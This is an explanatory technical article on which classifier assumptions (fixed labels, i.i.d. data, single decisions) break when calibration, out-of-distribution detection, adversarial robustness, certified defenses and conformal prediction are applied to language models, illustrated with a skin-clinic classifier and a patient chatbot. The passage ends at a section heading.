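# Which classifier assumptions fail when safety tools are applied to text generation

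## What do these safety tools assume about the model they protect?

Calibration, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, adversarial robustness and certified defenses are four families of methods for deciding how far to trust a machine-learning model. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. OOD detection flags inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Adversarial robustness methods aim to keep a model's answers correct when somebody deliberately alters the input, and a certified defense comes with a proof that no alteration up to a stated size can change the answer.

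Most of the standard definitions for neural networks come from papers published from 2016 to 2019, and the model in those papers is nearly always a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write open-ended text. Researchers who want to make them safe have often used the older methods, so the assumptions behind those methods matter.

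A skin clinic might use two systems. One is an image classifier. A nurse photographs a mole, and the classifier returns one of four labels (melanoma, other skin cancer, benign mole, other benign growth). The other is a chatbot for patients. A patient writes that a mole on her arm has got darker since spring and asks what she should do.

### Four tools for a classifier

A K-class classifier assigns each input one of the labels 1 to K. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) treats the input X and the true label Y as random variables with a joint distribution. The network returns a predicted label Ŷ and a confidence P̂. It computes one raw score per class, and the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. This gives K positive numbers that sum to one, and the largest is the confidence. For the clinic's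 photograph, the four numbers might be 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03.

Perfect calibration, in Guo and colleagues' definition, is the condition

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 photographs it labels with confidence 0.8 should have the right label. A clinic can then use the confidence scores to decide which cases to send to a doctor. Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer network on a benchmark of 100 image classes and found that its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy, while a 5-layer network with a 1998 design was well calibrated. A correction with a single parameter, fitted on held-out data, removed most of this gap on most of their datasets.

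Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs that should never have reached the classifier, such as a photograph of a dog. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Their baseline detector uses that same confidence, but only to rank inputs. Although the confidence was misleading as a probability, it still separated digits from noise fairly well. The detector's AUROC was 90%, which means that a randomly chosen digit got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image nine times out of ten.

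For adversarial robustness the usual statement is the one in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues. They look for the model parameters θ that minimize

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here S is the perturbation set, the changes δ that the adversary may make to the input x, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The inner maximum is the largest loss an allowed change can cause on one example, and the expectation averages this over the data. For images, S typically lets every pixel change by an amount too small for a person to notice. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on a benchmark of small color photographs, both against the strongest attacks they tried.

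Results of that kind show only that a specific attack failed to find a harmful change, and stronger attacks later broke many such defenses, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A certificate rules out a harmful change anywhere in the perturbation set. Their method classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most frequent class. The further that class leads the runner-up, the larger the radius within which the answer provably cannot change. On ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 image classes, they certified 49% of answers as correct under any change of length below 0.5, which is roughly enough to shift one color value of one pixel halfway across its range.

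### Three assumptions

All four definitions assume a fixed set of labels, 1 to K, chosen before training, with exactly one correct label for each input. The calibration formula uses this assumption in the event Ŷ = Y, an equality that a computer can check. Mądry and colleagues' formula uses it by keeping y the same while x changes, because an image of a melanoma still shows a melanoma after a few pixels are altered.

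A chatbot has no fixed list of possible answers. "See a doctor within two weeks" and "Please have a dermatologist look at this soon" are both good answers to a patient. A 300-word reply might contain the same advice and a false statement about sunscreen, making it unclear whether the reply counts as correct.

I.i.d. test points are the second assumption. The probability of a whole test set is the product D(x₁, y₁) × … × D(xₙ, yₙ), with the same distribution D that produced the training data. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (2021) has a compact version for the closed-set case: training and test examples both come from D, and the aim is the classifier f that minimizes the expected value of an error count, 1 if f(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise. Guo and colleagues likewise assume one distribution for training, validation and test data. (Some statistical methods need only exchangeability,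 the weaker condition that reordering the data leaves their joint probability unchanged.)

The clinic makes this assumption about its classifier when it measures accuracy on last year's photographs and relies on the figure for next week's. That is reasonable if the camera and the patients stay much the same. The chatbot's inputs are less predictable, because patients can write in any language and at any length, and can paste in a magazine article or a laboratory report. It is also hard to define what those inputs should be compared with, because the training data may cover most of the public internet. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, conclude that for such models a held-out i.i.d. test set hardly exists any more.

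A classifier also makes a single decision with a known loss. Each input x gets one output f(x), which is scored once by the loss L(x, y, f(x)) and has no effect on the next input. The loss is zero for the correct label and never negative. For the skin classifier, the clinic could fill in a table of 4 × 4 = 16 losses, with a high loss for calling a melanoma benign and a lower one for the reverse. The table would cover every mistake the program can make.

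Nobody can write a table of losses for a medical chatbot's replies. Rando and colleagues argue that safety properties of language models have no formal loss function because they are qualitative, dependent on context and often subjective. A reply also affects the rest of the conversation, since a reassuring first answer may lead the patient to ask about sun cream rather than appointments. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most work on the uncertainty of language models still centers on single-turn question answering, although developers increasingly deploy the models as agents that carry out long tasks.

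### Where the phrase "closed world" comes from

In logic, the closed-world assumption is the rule that any statement not known to be true is false. For example, if a timetable lists no train at 9:15, we assume there isn't one. Raymond Reiter formalized the rule.

The phrase entered the literature on recognizing objects in images with Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. Almost every experiment in the field, they pointed out, was "closed set": the test contained only classes that the system had seen in training. They contrasted this with open-set recognition, in which unknown classes turn up at test time, and proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

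openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes) ).

Target classes are those the system has to identify. Ordinary multiclass classification has the same number of training, target and test classes, so its openness is 0%. If the skin classifier is trained to identify four classes but the nurse's photographs show sixty conditions, openness is 1 − √(8/64), or about 65%.

Scheirer and colleagues used a dog detector to explain what goes wrong. A support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, separates dogs from birds and frogs with a flat boundary. Everything on the dog side, including a raccoon, counts as a dog, however far it is from any dog in the training set. To fix this, they added a penalty, which they called open space risk, for the share of the "dog" region that is far from known examples, and let the classifier answer "unknown".

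*Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) later allowed the list of known classes to grow over time. Bendale (2016) extended the problem to deep networks, which engineers had designed for closed-set recognition, like most earlier systems. In *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), Boult and colleagues reviewed this work and argued that a classifier is not necessarily uncertain about an input from an unknown class, and that the techniques available at the time were insufficient for deep networks.

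OOD detection developed alongside this literature, and for classifiers the two are largely the same problem, according to the survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* defines the closed-world assumption more broadly than missing classes alone, however, as the assumption that test data are i.i.d. with the training data. It distinguishes semantic shift, in which new classes appear (a skin disease that is not on the list), from covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but the inputs change (a new camera). Both definitions are still in use. In the broad sense, the closed-world assumption is that the designers know every possible answer and every kind of input.

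Almost all of this work removed limits only on the model's inputs. An open-set classifier accepts photographs of anything, but it still has only K + 1 possible outputs, the K known labels and "unknown".

### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary V. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines the model as a function that takes the text so far, called the context, and returns a probability for each token in V. In autoregressive generation, the program computes these probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the context and repeats until it draws a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Because the draws are random, the same prompt generally leads to different replies.

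By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole reply y₁, …, y_L to a prompt x is a product of the next-token probabilities:

P(y₁, …, y_L | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

Suppose the reply to the patient begins "See a doctor", and the three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, each given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole opening is their product, 0.36.

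Each factor is the output of a classifier in the strict sense. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, describe next-token prediction as classification over the vocabulary, and the vocabulary is a closed set of labels. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for both models, and *The African Language Tax* (2026) found a range from about 100,000 to 250,000 across the systems it compared. During training, each step has exactly one correct label, the token that came next in the training text.

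The tools seemed to carry over to text generation. The calibration formula applies unchanged when K is set to the vocabulary size. Among tokens predicted at 0.8, four in five should turn out to be the next token. Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence score is closely related to perplexity, which measures how improbable the tokens of a text are on average. Ren and colleagues treat perplexity as the natural first candidate for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

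The patient, however, cares about the whole reply, not the next token, and the set of possible replies is far larger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, about the length of one ordinary sentence. With the gpt-oss vocabulary, the number is closer to 10¹⁰⁶. The set is finite, but no one can go through it, let alone mark which replies are correct.

A text generator's possible outputs are not mutually exclusive answers, because differently worded strings can mean the same thing. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh." and "It is Edinburgh.", which have the same content but separate probabilities. The probability of either string is easy to compute by multiplying the conditional probabilities of its tokens. The probability that the model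 will name Edinburgh in some form is a sum over every string that does so, which nobody can compute exactly. Calibration methods for text therefore often group differently worded outputs into semantic classes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that researchers have also not agreed on how to turn the probability of a sequence into a score for deciding when a model should abstain, even when the prompt is a classification question.

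The loop also affects the other two assumptions. From the second token on, the model's input includes its own earlier output, so the inputs to successive classifications are not independent draws. Each classification also changes the input to the next, so none is a single decision in the earlier sense. Ren and colleagues expected unfamiliar inputs to be more dangerous for text generators than for classifiers, partly because an early error can carry over into later steps and grow.

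### Getting back to a few classes

The usual way to get from generated text back to a short list of labels is to use a judge, a model or program that sorts the text into a few classes. Nazeri and colleagues write the judge as a function H that assigns 0 (harmless) or 1 (harmful) to any token sequence up to a maximum length. H can be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Early studies of attacks on chatbots searched replies for fixed phrases. According to Rando and colleagues, it has since become customary to use another language model as the judge.

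With a judge in place, each random reply to a prompt gets a label of 0 or 1, and a researcher can estimate or try to bound the probability of a 1. The clinic could instead have a judge sort replies to the patient into three classes: "advises a medical examination", "gives false reassurance" and "neither". Sentences such as "the chatbot gives false reassurance in fewer than 1% of cases" then have a definite meaning again, though that meaning depends on the judge. Herbold and Lemmerich model the interpretation of a text as a separate random process, after the wording of the prompt and the generation of the reply. The reliability of judges has to be tested empirically.

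The four tools depend on the three assumptions to different degrees, and they vary most in the column for i.i.d. data. OOD detection is designed for inputs that violate this assumption, but it needs a reference distribution to compare them with. A certificate for one photograph holds wherever the photograph came from. Only the average over a test set, such as Cohen and colleagues' 49%, depends on how the data was collected.

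| Tool | Fixed label set | I.i.d. test points | Single decision with a known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Yes: "right" means that the predicted label equals the true one | Yes: held-out data stand in for future data | Yes: one confidence per input, and each answer is simply right or wrong |
| OOD detection | Partly: the confidence baseline needs the class list, while methods that model the density of the inputs do not | Partly: needs a fixed reference distribution, but expects some inputs from outside it | Partly: scores each input separately, without a loss for the answer |
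| Adversarial robustness | Yes: the correct label stays the same under every allowed change | Partly: for the average over inputs, not for the change, which the adversary picks | Yes: the worst-case loss of one output |
| Certified defenses | Yes: in randomized smoothing, the radius depends on the probabilities of the top two classes | Only for averages over a test set, not for the certificate at one input | Yes: one prediction for one input, which must stay constant |

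## Can a model be calibrated when there is no fixed list of answers?

Checking calibration requires knowing how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was right. For the chatbot, unlike the skin classifier, it is not obvious what the confidence should refer to. It could refer to the next token, the exact wording of the reply, or what the reply tells the patient.

### Calibration error and temperature scaling

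Nobody can check the calibration condition exactly, because confidence is a continuous number and a test set has few predictions, if any, at exactly 0.8. Guo and colleagues therefore grouped predictions into bins of equal width, 15 in their experiments, and compared average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions nₘ in each bin:

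ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × | accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m |.

Suppose the clinic tests its classifier on 1,000 photographs. On 600 of them, average confidence is 0.95 and accuracy is 0.90. On the other 400, average confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Guo and colleagues' one-parameter correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by the same number T, the temperature, before the softmax. For the photograph with probabilities 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.80 to about 0.55. The order of the labels doesn't change, so accuracy doesn't either. Guo and colleagues chose T to minimize the log loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label) on held-out data. For their 110-layer network on 100 image classes, the ECE fell from 16.5% to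 1.3%. A more flexible correction, which multiplied the scores by a matrix of fitted numbers, overfitted the held-out data and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

### Why calibrated tokens do not give calibrated answers

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, writes "Paris" with probability 0.40, "It's Paris" with probability 0.25 and "The capital of France is Paris" with probability 0.15. It writes "Lyon" with probability 0.12 and "Marseille" with probability 0.08. The most likely string has a probability of only 0.40, but the three strings that name Paris have a total probability of 0.80. A calibration test should compare this total with how often the model is right.

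Longer strings are also less probable. A sentence of thirty tokens, each with probability 0.97, has a probability of 0.97³⁰, or about 0.40. This is the chance that the model generates that exact wording, and a true sentence and a false one can have the same probability.

Token-level calibration also averages over very different kinds of tokens. For example, a model might predict 1,000 tokens at confidence 0.8. Of these, 900 are commas, articles and other routine items, of which it gets 82% right, and 100 are names and dates, of which it gets 62% right. That makes 738 + 62 = 800 correct predictions, so the model is perfectly calibrated at this confidence level even though it is 18 percentage points overconfident about names and dates.

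Temperature scaling is convenient for classifiers mainly because it never changes the prediction. In text generation, it can change which answer is most likely. Suppose a model has five possible replies, each determined by its first token. One reply gives answer A and has probability 0.40. The other four are wordings of answer B and have probability 0.15 each, so B is the likelier answer, at 0.60. A temperature of 0.5 squares the five probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which makes A the likelier answer, at 0.64.

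Token calibration is enough when one token is the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice question with options A to D. For other questions, someone has to decide which strings count as the same answer.

### The collapsing function

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, build that decision into the definition of calibration. They introduce a collapsing function B, which takes a question x and a text z and returns one of K classes, where K can be as large as one likes. In the example, B sends the first three strings to the class "Paris". The model's distribution over strings then induces a distribution over classes:

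π(k | x) = sum of p(z | x) over all texts z with B(x, z) = k.

The largest of these class probabilities is the semantic confidence. The most likely class counts as right if it contains the reference answer. A model is semantically calibrated if, for example, the most likely class is right for 70% of the questions with semantic confidence 0.7. This is the usual definition of calibration for classifiers, applied to the classifier formed by combining the language model with B.

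Nakkiran and colleagues estimated these probabilities by sampling 50 replies per question and counting how many fell into each class. For math problems with a bare final answer, B was a short program that extracted and normalized the answer. For trivia, B was a language model that reduced each reply to a short answer and grouped answers with the same meaning, so "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" fell into one class.

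During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text by minimizing the log loss on exact tokens. It is not obvious why this should produce calibrated answers. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a mechanism, but they fully prove only one part of it and prove weaker versions of the rest.

They prove an equivalence between calibration and what they call local loss optimality. Take all questions on which a model has semantic confidence c, and let a be the share on which its top class is right. Now multiply the probability of every string in the top class by e^τ, for some number τ, and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one. The average log loss on these questions changes by

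log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ.

At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a. If confidence c is 0.7 and accuracy a is 0.6, the slope is positive, so a slightly negative τ lowers the loss. The best τ brings the confidence down to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero, and no value of τ lowers the loss because the expression is convex. A model is therefore semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The theorem holds for any collapsing function.

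The next part is the assumption that pretraining leaves no easy improvements unused. If a base model (one that has been through pretraining only) could easily learn an adjustment that reduces its loss, it has probably done so already. This seems plausible, if only because the assumption is weak, since it does not require the model to be close to the best possible one.

The adjustment may still be hard to learn, because it applies to whole answers and a language model can only change the probabilities of next tokens. To make "Paris" answers rarer, the model has to lower the probability of first tokens that tend to lead to Paris, but a token such as "The" might lead to either Paris or Lyon. The required factor for each candidate token is 1 − g + g·e^τ, where g is the probability that a reply continuing with that token will end in the top class. A model can therefore learn the adjustment only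 if it can estimate g, including before it has written anything. Estimating g doesn't require identifying the correct answer, because g depends only on which answer the model is likely to give.

Three predictions follow. Base models should be calibrated on questions they answer directly. Models trained further with rewards or human preferences, as most chatbots are, may not be, because that training no longer minimizes the log loss. Chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, should also harm calibration, since on a hard problem the model cannot predict at the start which answer its reasoning will reach.

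### What the tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Two datasets contained mathematics problems, at primary-school and competition level, and two contained factual questions. The models were either base models or instruction-tuned ones, which are trained further to follow requests. They answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or (for mathematics only) after a chain of thought. Combining the two types of model with the three styles of answer gives six configurations.

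Base models that answered directly were well calibrated almost everywhere, in short form and in full sentences. Models with under a billion parameters did about as well as the largest. The other four configurations were unreliable. The errors for three base models and their instruction-tuned versions on the competition problems, measured with a smoothed form of the ECE on a scale from 0 to 1, are typical of the split:

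| Model | Base, short | Base, sentence | Base, chain-of-thought | Tuned, short | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

A model can have an error of 0.95 only if it gives nearly the same answer every time and is nearly always wrong. The format may have contributed to the error, since Qwen models often reasoned at length even when prompted for a single word, and the team discarded such replies.

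The type of further training seems to matter. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example replies with the ordinary log loss, and a version that was then trained on preferences between pairs of replies. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. Base models using chain-of-thought were underconfident on mathematics. Their most common final answer to the primary-school problems was almost always right, but the share of the 50 samples that gave this answer was lower than its accuracy.

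To test the mechanism more directly, the team trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's own final answers from the question alone. Calibration error was low where this prediction was easy. The prediction was hard for the chain-of-thought runs and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from 15 data points on one dataset.

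The difference from image classifiers may come from when training stops. Guo and colleagues saw a network's test error fall from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the test data got worse. Engineers who care about accuracy keep training at that point, whereas those who pretrain language models watch the loss and stop when it gets worse. Nakkiran and colleagues add that some classifiers are severely overconfident, while others, including those in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), are well calibrated.

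All four datasets have short reference answers. The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the pretraining data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on questions chosen to elicit popular misconceptions.

### Semantic entropy and stated confidence

Sampling and grouping can also be used just to flag doubtful answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how widely a model's answers are spread over meanings in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A program samples several replies, groups those that imply one another, and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ πₖ log πₖ. In the example of the French capital, the entropy of the five strings is 1.45, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five options. Grouping lowers it to 0.63, because most of the apparent uncertainty was about wording.

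According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy detected errors better than token-level confidence, on both short questions and longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues meant it to detect confabulations, which are outputs that are both wrong and arbitrary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes their typical sign as incompatible answers when the same question is repeated. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time, its semantic entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong. Semantic entropy is also only a score for ranking answers. Agreement among samples can be read as a probability of being right only if the model is calibrated, and later tests by Nakkiran and colleagues found calibration reliably only in base models that answered directly.

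Asking the model how sure it is, known as verbalized confidence, takes less compute. It needs one reply and no access to probabilities. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested this method on eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from two datasets and stated a whole-number confidence, which Shen divided by 100. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both datasets, regardless of accuracy. Larger models were better calibrated because they were right more often, not because they expressed more doubt.

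Temperature scaling cannot fix the worst of these cases. For a single confidence c, it divides log(c / (1 − c)) by T. If c is above one half, the result is positive for every positive T, so the corrected confidence also stays above one half. A model that always states more than 50% but is right less than half the time therefore still has an ECE of at least 0.5 minus its accuracy after scaling. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and dataset ended within one percentage point of this minimum. Adding a fitted constant to the formula (Platt scaling) allows the corrected confidence to fall below one half. For the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on school science questions, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

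That repair is of limited use. The model was right on 25.5% of the questions, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.516, barely better than chance. A program that attached "about 25%" to every answer would have done nearly as well. Shen proves that a strictly increasing correction never changes the AUROC, and the highest AUROC among the eleven models was 0.655. Shen also found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions in this multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, one of the two datasets, so the options had to be shuffled.

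These results come from small models choosing from a fixed set of options, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems or about free text. Verbalized confidence is useful in free text because a model can attach it to any claim, but checking its calibration still requires a person or some other judge to decide whether the claim was true.

### Long answers that are partly right

Sampling and grouping whole replies does not help much with a 300-word reply like the one to the patient, which might combine sound advice with a false statement about sunscreen. Fifty replies of that length will rarely agree in every detail. If each forms its own class, the semantic confidence is 1/50, or 0.02, regardless of how good the advice is.

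One option is to call a reply wrong if it contains any falsehood. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adopts this rule for open-ended text, but notes that counting degrees of error would be more natural. The rule tends to penalize long replies. If a reply has ten independent claims, each true with probability 0.95, the probability that it has no errors is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the claims are either all true or all false, the probability is 0.95. Calibrated confidence in each claim therefore does not determine confidence in the reply. The rule also treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is entirely false.

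Splitting the reply into claims keeps more information, because each claim can have its own confidence and verdict. But scoring each claim ignores omissions, so a reply can get every statement right and still fail to tell the patient to see a doctor.

### From generating text to recognizing valid text

Sorting whole texts into valid ones and errors also allows a theorem about how often a model must be wrong. Kalai and colleagues consider a finite set of plausible strings, divided into valid strings (V) and errors (E). They compare generating a string with classifying strings as valid or not. The generation error rate, err, is the probability that the model writes a string in E. Classifiers are tested on an even mixture of valid strings, drawn from the training distribution, and errors, drawn uniformly from E.

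Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of error strings. Kalai and colleagues show that

err ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ is the difference between the probability that text the model writes is among the accepted strings and the probability that training text is.

The proof bounds the classifier's two kinds of mistake and adds them. Every error string that the classifier wrongly accepts has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the share of E that it accepts cannot exceed the model's probability of writing one of those strings. For the valid strings that it wrongly rejects, their total probability in the training data is within δ of the model's probability of writing any rejected string. At most |V| of the rejected strings are valid, and each has a model probability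 of at most 1/|E|, so together they contribute at most |V|/|E| to the model's probability. The rest is the model's probability of writing rejected error strings. Adding the two bounds gives the inequality.

So a model that cannot tell valid strings from errors will also write errors. This is clearest for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, and the right one cannot be inferred from other people's birthdays. The result for such facts extends one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts a term for sample size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million.

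The theorem assumes error-free training data, which is unrealistic but harmless, since Kalai and colleagues expect noisy data to increase errors. It also requires errors to greatly outnumber valid strings. With many prompts, the second term becomes the largest number of valid replies to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. If a collection includes a request for a poem and a true-or-false question, this ratio is enormous and the bound is uninformative. The theorem is therefore most informative for a set of similar factual questions. Finally, the prompt and reply alone must determine whether the reply is valid, which excludes cases where validity depends on something the user meant but did not write.

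Finally, δ must be small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small, for nearly the same reason as in Nakkiran and colleagues' mechanism. δ is the slope of the loss when one rescales the probabilities of the accepted strings, so if δ were above zero, rescaling could easily lower the loss. This is a weak kind of calibration, at a single threshold, but it means that calibration does not prevent false statements. For example, a base model that has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates is perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 1/365 in each date, but it is wrong 364 times in 365.

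The theorem does not make errors unavoidable either. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise writes "I don't know" makes none, but it is a poor model of its training text, so its δ is large. Post-training could move a chatbot in that direction but often does not, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the usual tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an "I don't know", so a guess could never lower the score.

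### How often current models guess

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question include a confidence target t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9, an error loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. An examiner can then check calibration from behavior by comparing error rates at different targets, without extracting a probability from the model or listing all the ways to phrase an answer.

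Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a factual benchmark called AA-Omniscience that deducts points for wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort was 51%, down from 92%. Accuracy rose only modestly, so the rate fell mainly because the model declined more often. Among earlier models, the rate was 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

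The rate does not measure knowledge. The lowest rate on one version of Artificial Analysis's results page, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, and a program that declined every question would score 0%. The rate does not measure calibration either, because a model can guess often and still give confidence levels that match its accuracy.

At least one prominent ranking now penalizes wrong guesses. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, reports that the firm's overall Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding wrong guesses. The smaller weight can still have a large effect. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest. If the index simply adds the two weighted rates, one more guess raises its total only if the chance of being right is above about 77%.

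### Which questions admit a collapsing function

Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem holds for any collapsing function, but the function is useful only if people who apply it agree on which replies give the same answer, each reply falls into one class, and only one class is correct. Questions about capitals, sums and dates meet these conditions, as do yes-or-no questions with settled answers. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers instead of a single one, needs a similar grouping when the answers are text.

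A difficult mathematics problem also passes this test, since its final answer is easy to extract. But the model can't predict its own answer to such a problem in advance, so its calibration should be measured rather than expected from pretraining.

The prompt "Name a river in France" has clear answer classes, but many of them are correct. A model that divides its replies evenly among ten real rivers has a semantic confidence of 0.10 and is always right. One could instead merge all acceptable replies into a single class and let a judge decide what is acceptable. Suppose every reference reply is acceptable, and on each prompt the model writes an acceptable reply with probability 0.7. Its confidence in the class "acceptable" is then 0.7, but the reference falls into that class every time, so the calibration error is 0.3. By the equivalence theorem, the model could lower its loss by moving probability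 toward acceptable replies. This would require it to recognize them, which is the classification task in Kalai and colleagues' reduction. With only these two classes, calibrating the model is therefore as hard as making it write acceptable replies.

For the patient's question about her mole, a collapsing function can handle only one aspect of the reply at a time. It could sort replies into two or three classes by whether they advise an examination, and doctors could supply the correct class. Confidence in that class would not cover the remark about sunscreen or the rest of the conversation. For an essay, a poem or advice on whether to change jobs, there is usually no agreed rule for when two replies give the same answer, let alone a single correct class. One can still ask for calibrated confidence in the factual claims these replies contain, or in a guard model's verdict on them, but not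 in the text as a whole.

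## Do statistical coverage guarantees survive open-ended answers?

Conformal prediction requires less of a model than calibration does. It produces a set of answers with a proven bound on how often the set misses the right one, and the bound holds even if the model's confidence is very inaccurate.

### Split conformal prediction for a classifier

To add such a guarantee to its skin classifier, the clinic needs photographs that doctors have diagnosed and that it kept out of training, say 100 of them. Each photograph's score is one minus the probability the classifier gave the true label, so a high score means the classifier did badly. The clinic sorts the scores and, for 90% coverage, takes the 91st smallest as its threshold. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set for a new photograph contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph with label probabilities of 0.80,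 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03 gets one label, and a photograph with 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 gets three.

With n calibration examples and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. Here 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91. The 1 in n + 1 counts the new photograph. If the 101 photographs are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores (ignoring ties). The set misses the true label only if the new score ranks 92nd or higher, and the probability of that is 10/101, or 9.9%. Using the 90th score as the threshold would raise the probability to 10.9%, above the permitted 10%.

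The proof makes only one other assumption about the classifier, which is that the clinic fixes the scoring rule before it looks at the calibration scores. A poor classifier has the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger.

Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* that the guarantee is marginal, meaning the 90% is an average over both the calibration photographs and the new one. If benign moles make up 80% of the photographs and their sets contain the true label 95% of the time, coverage for the other photographs can be as low as 70%.

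### When nobody can list the answers

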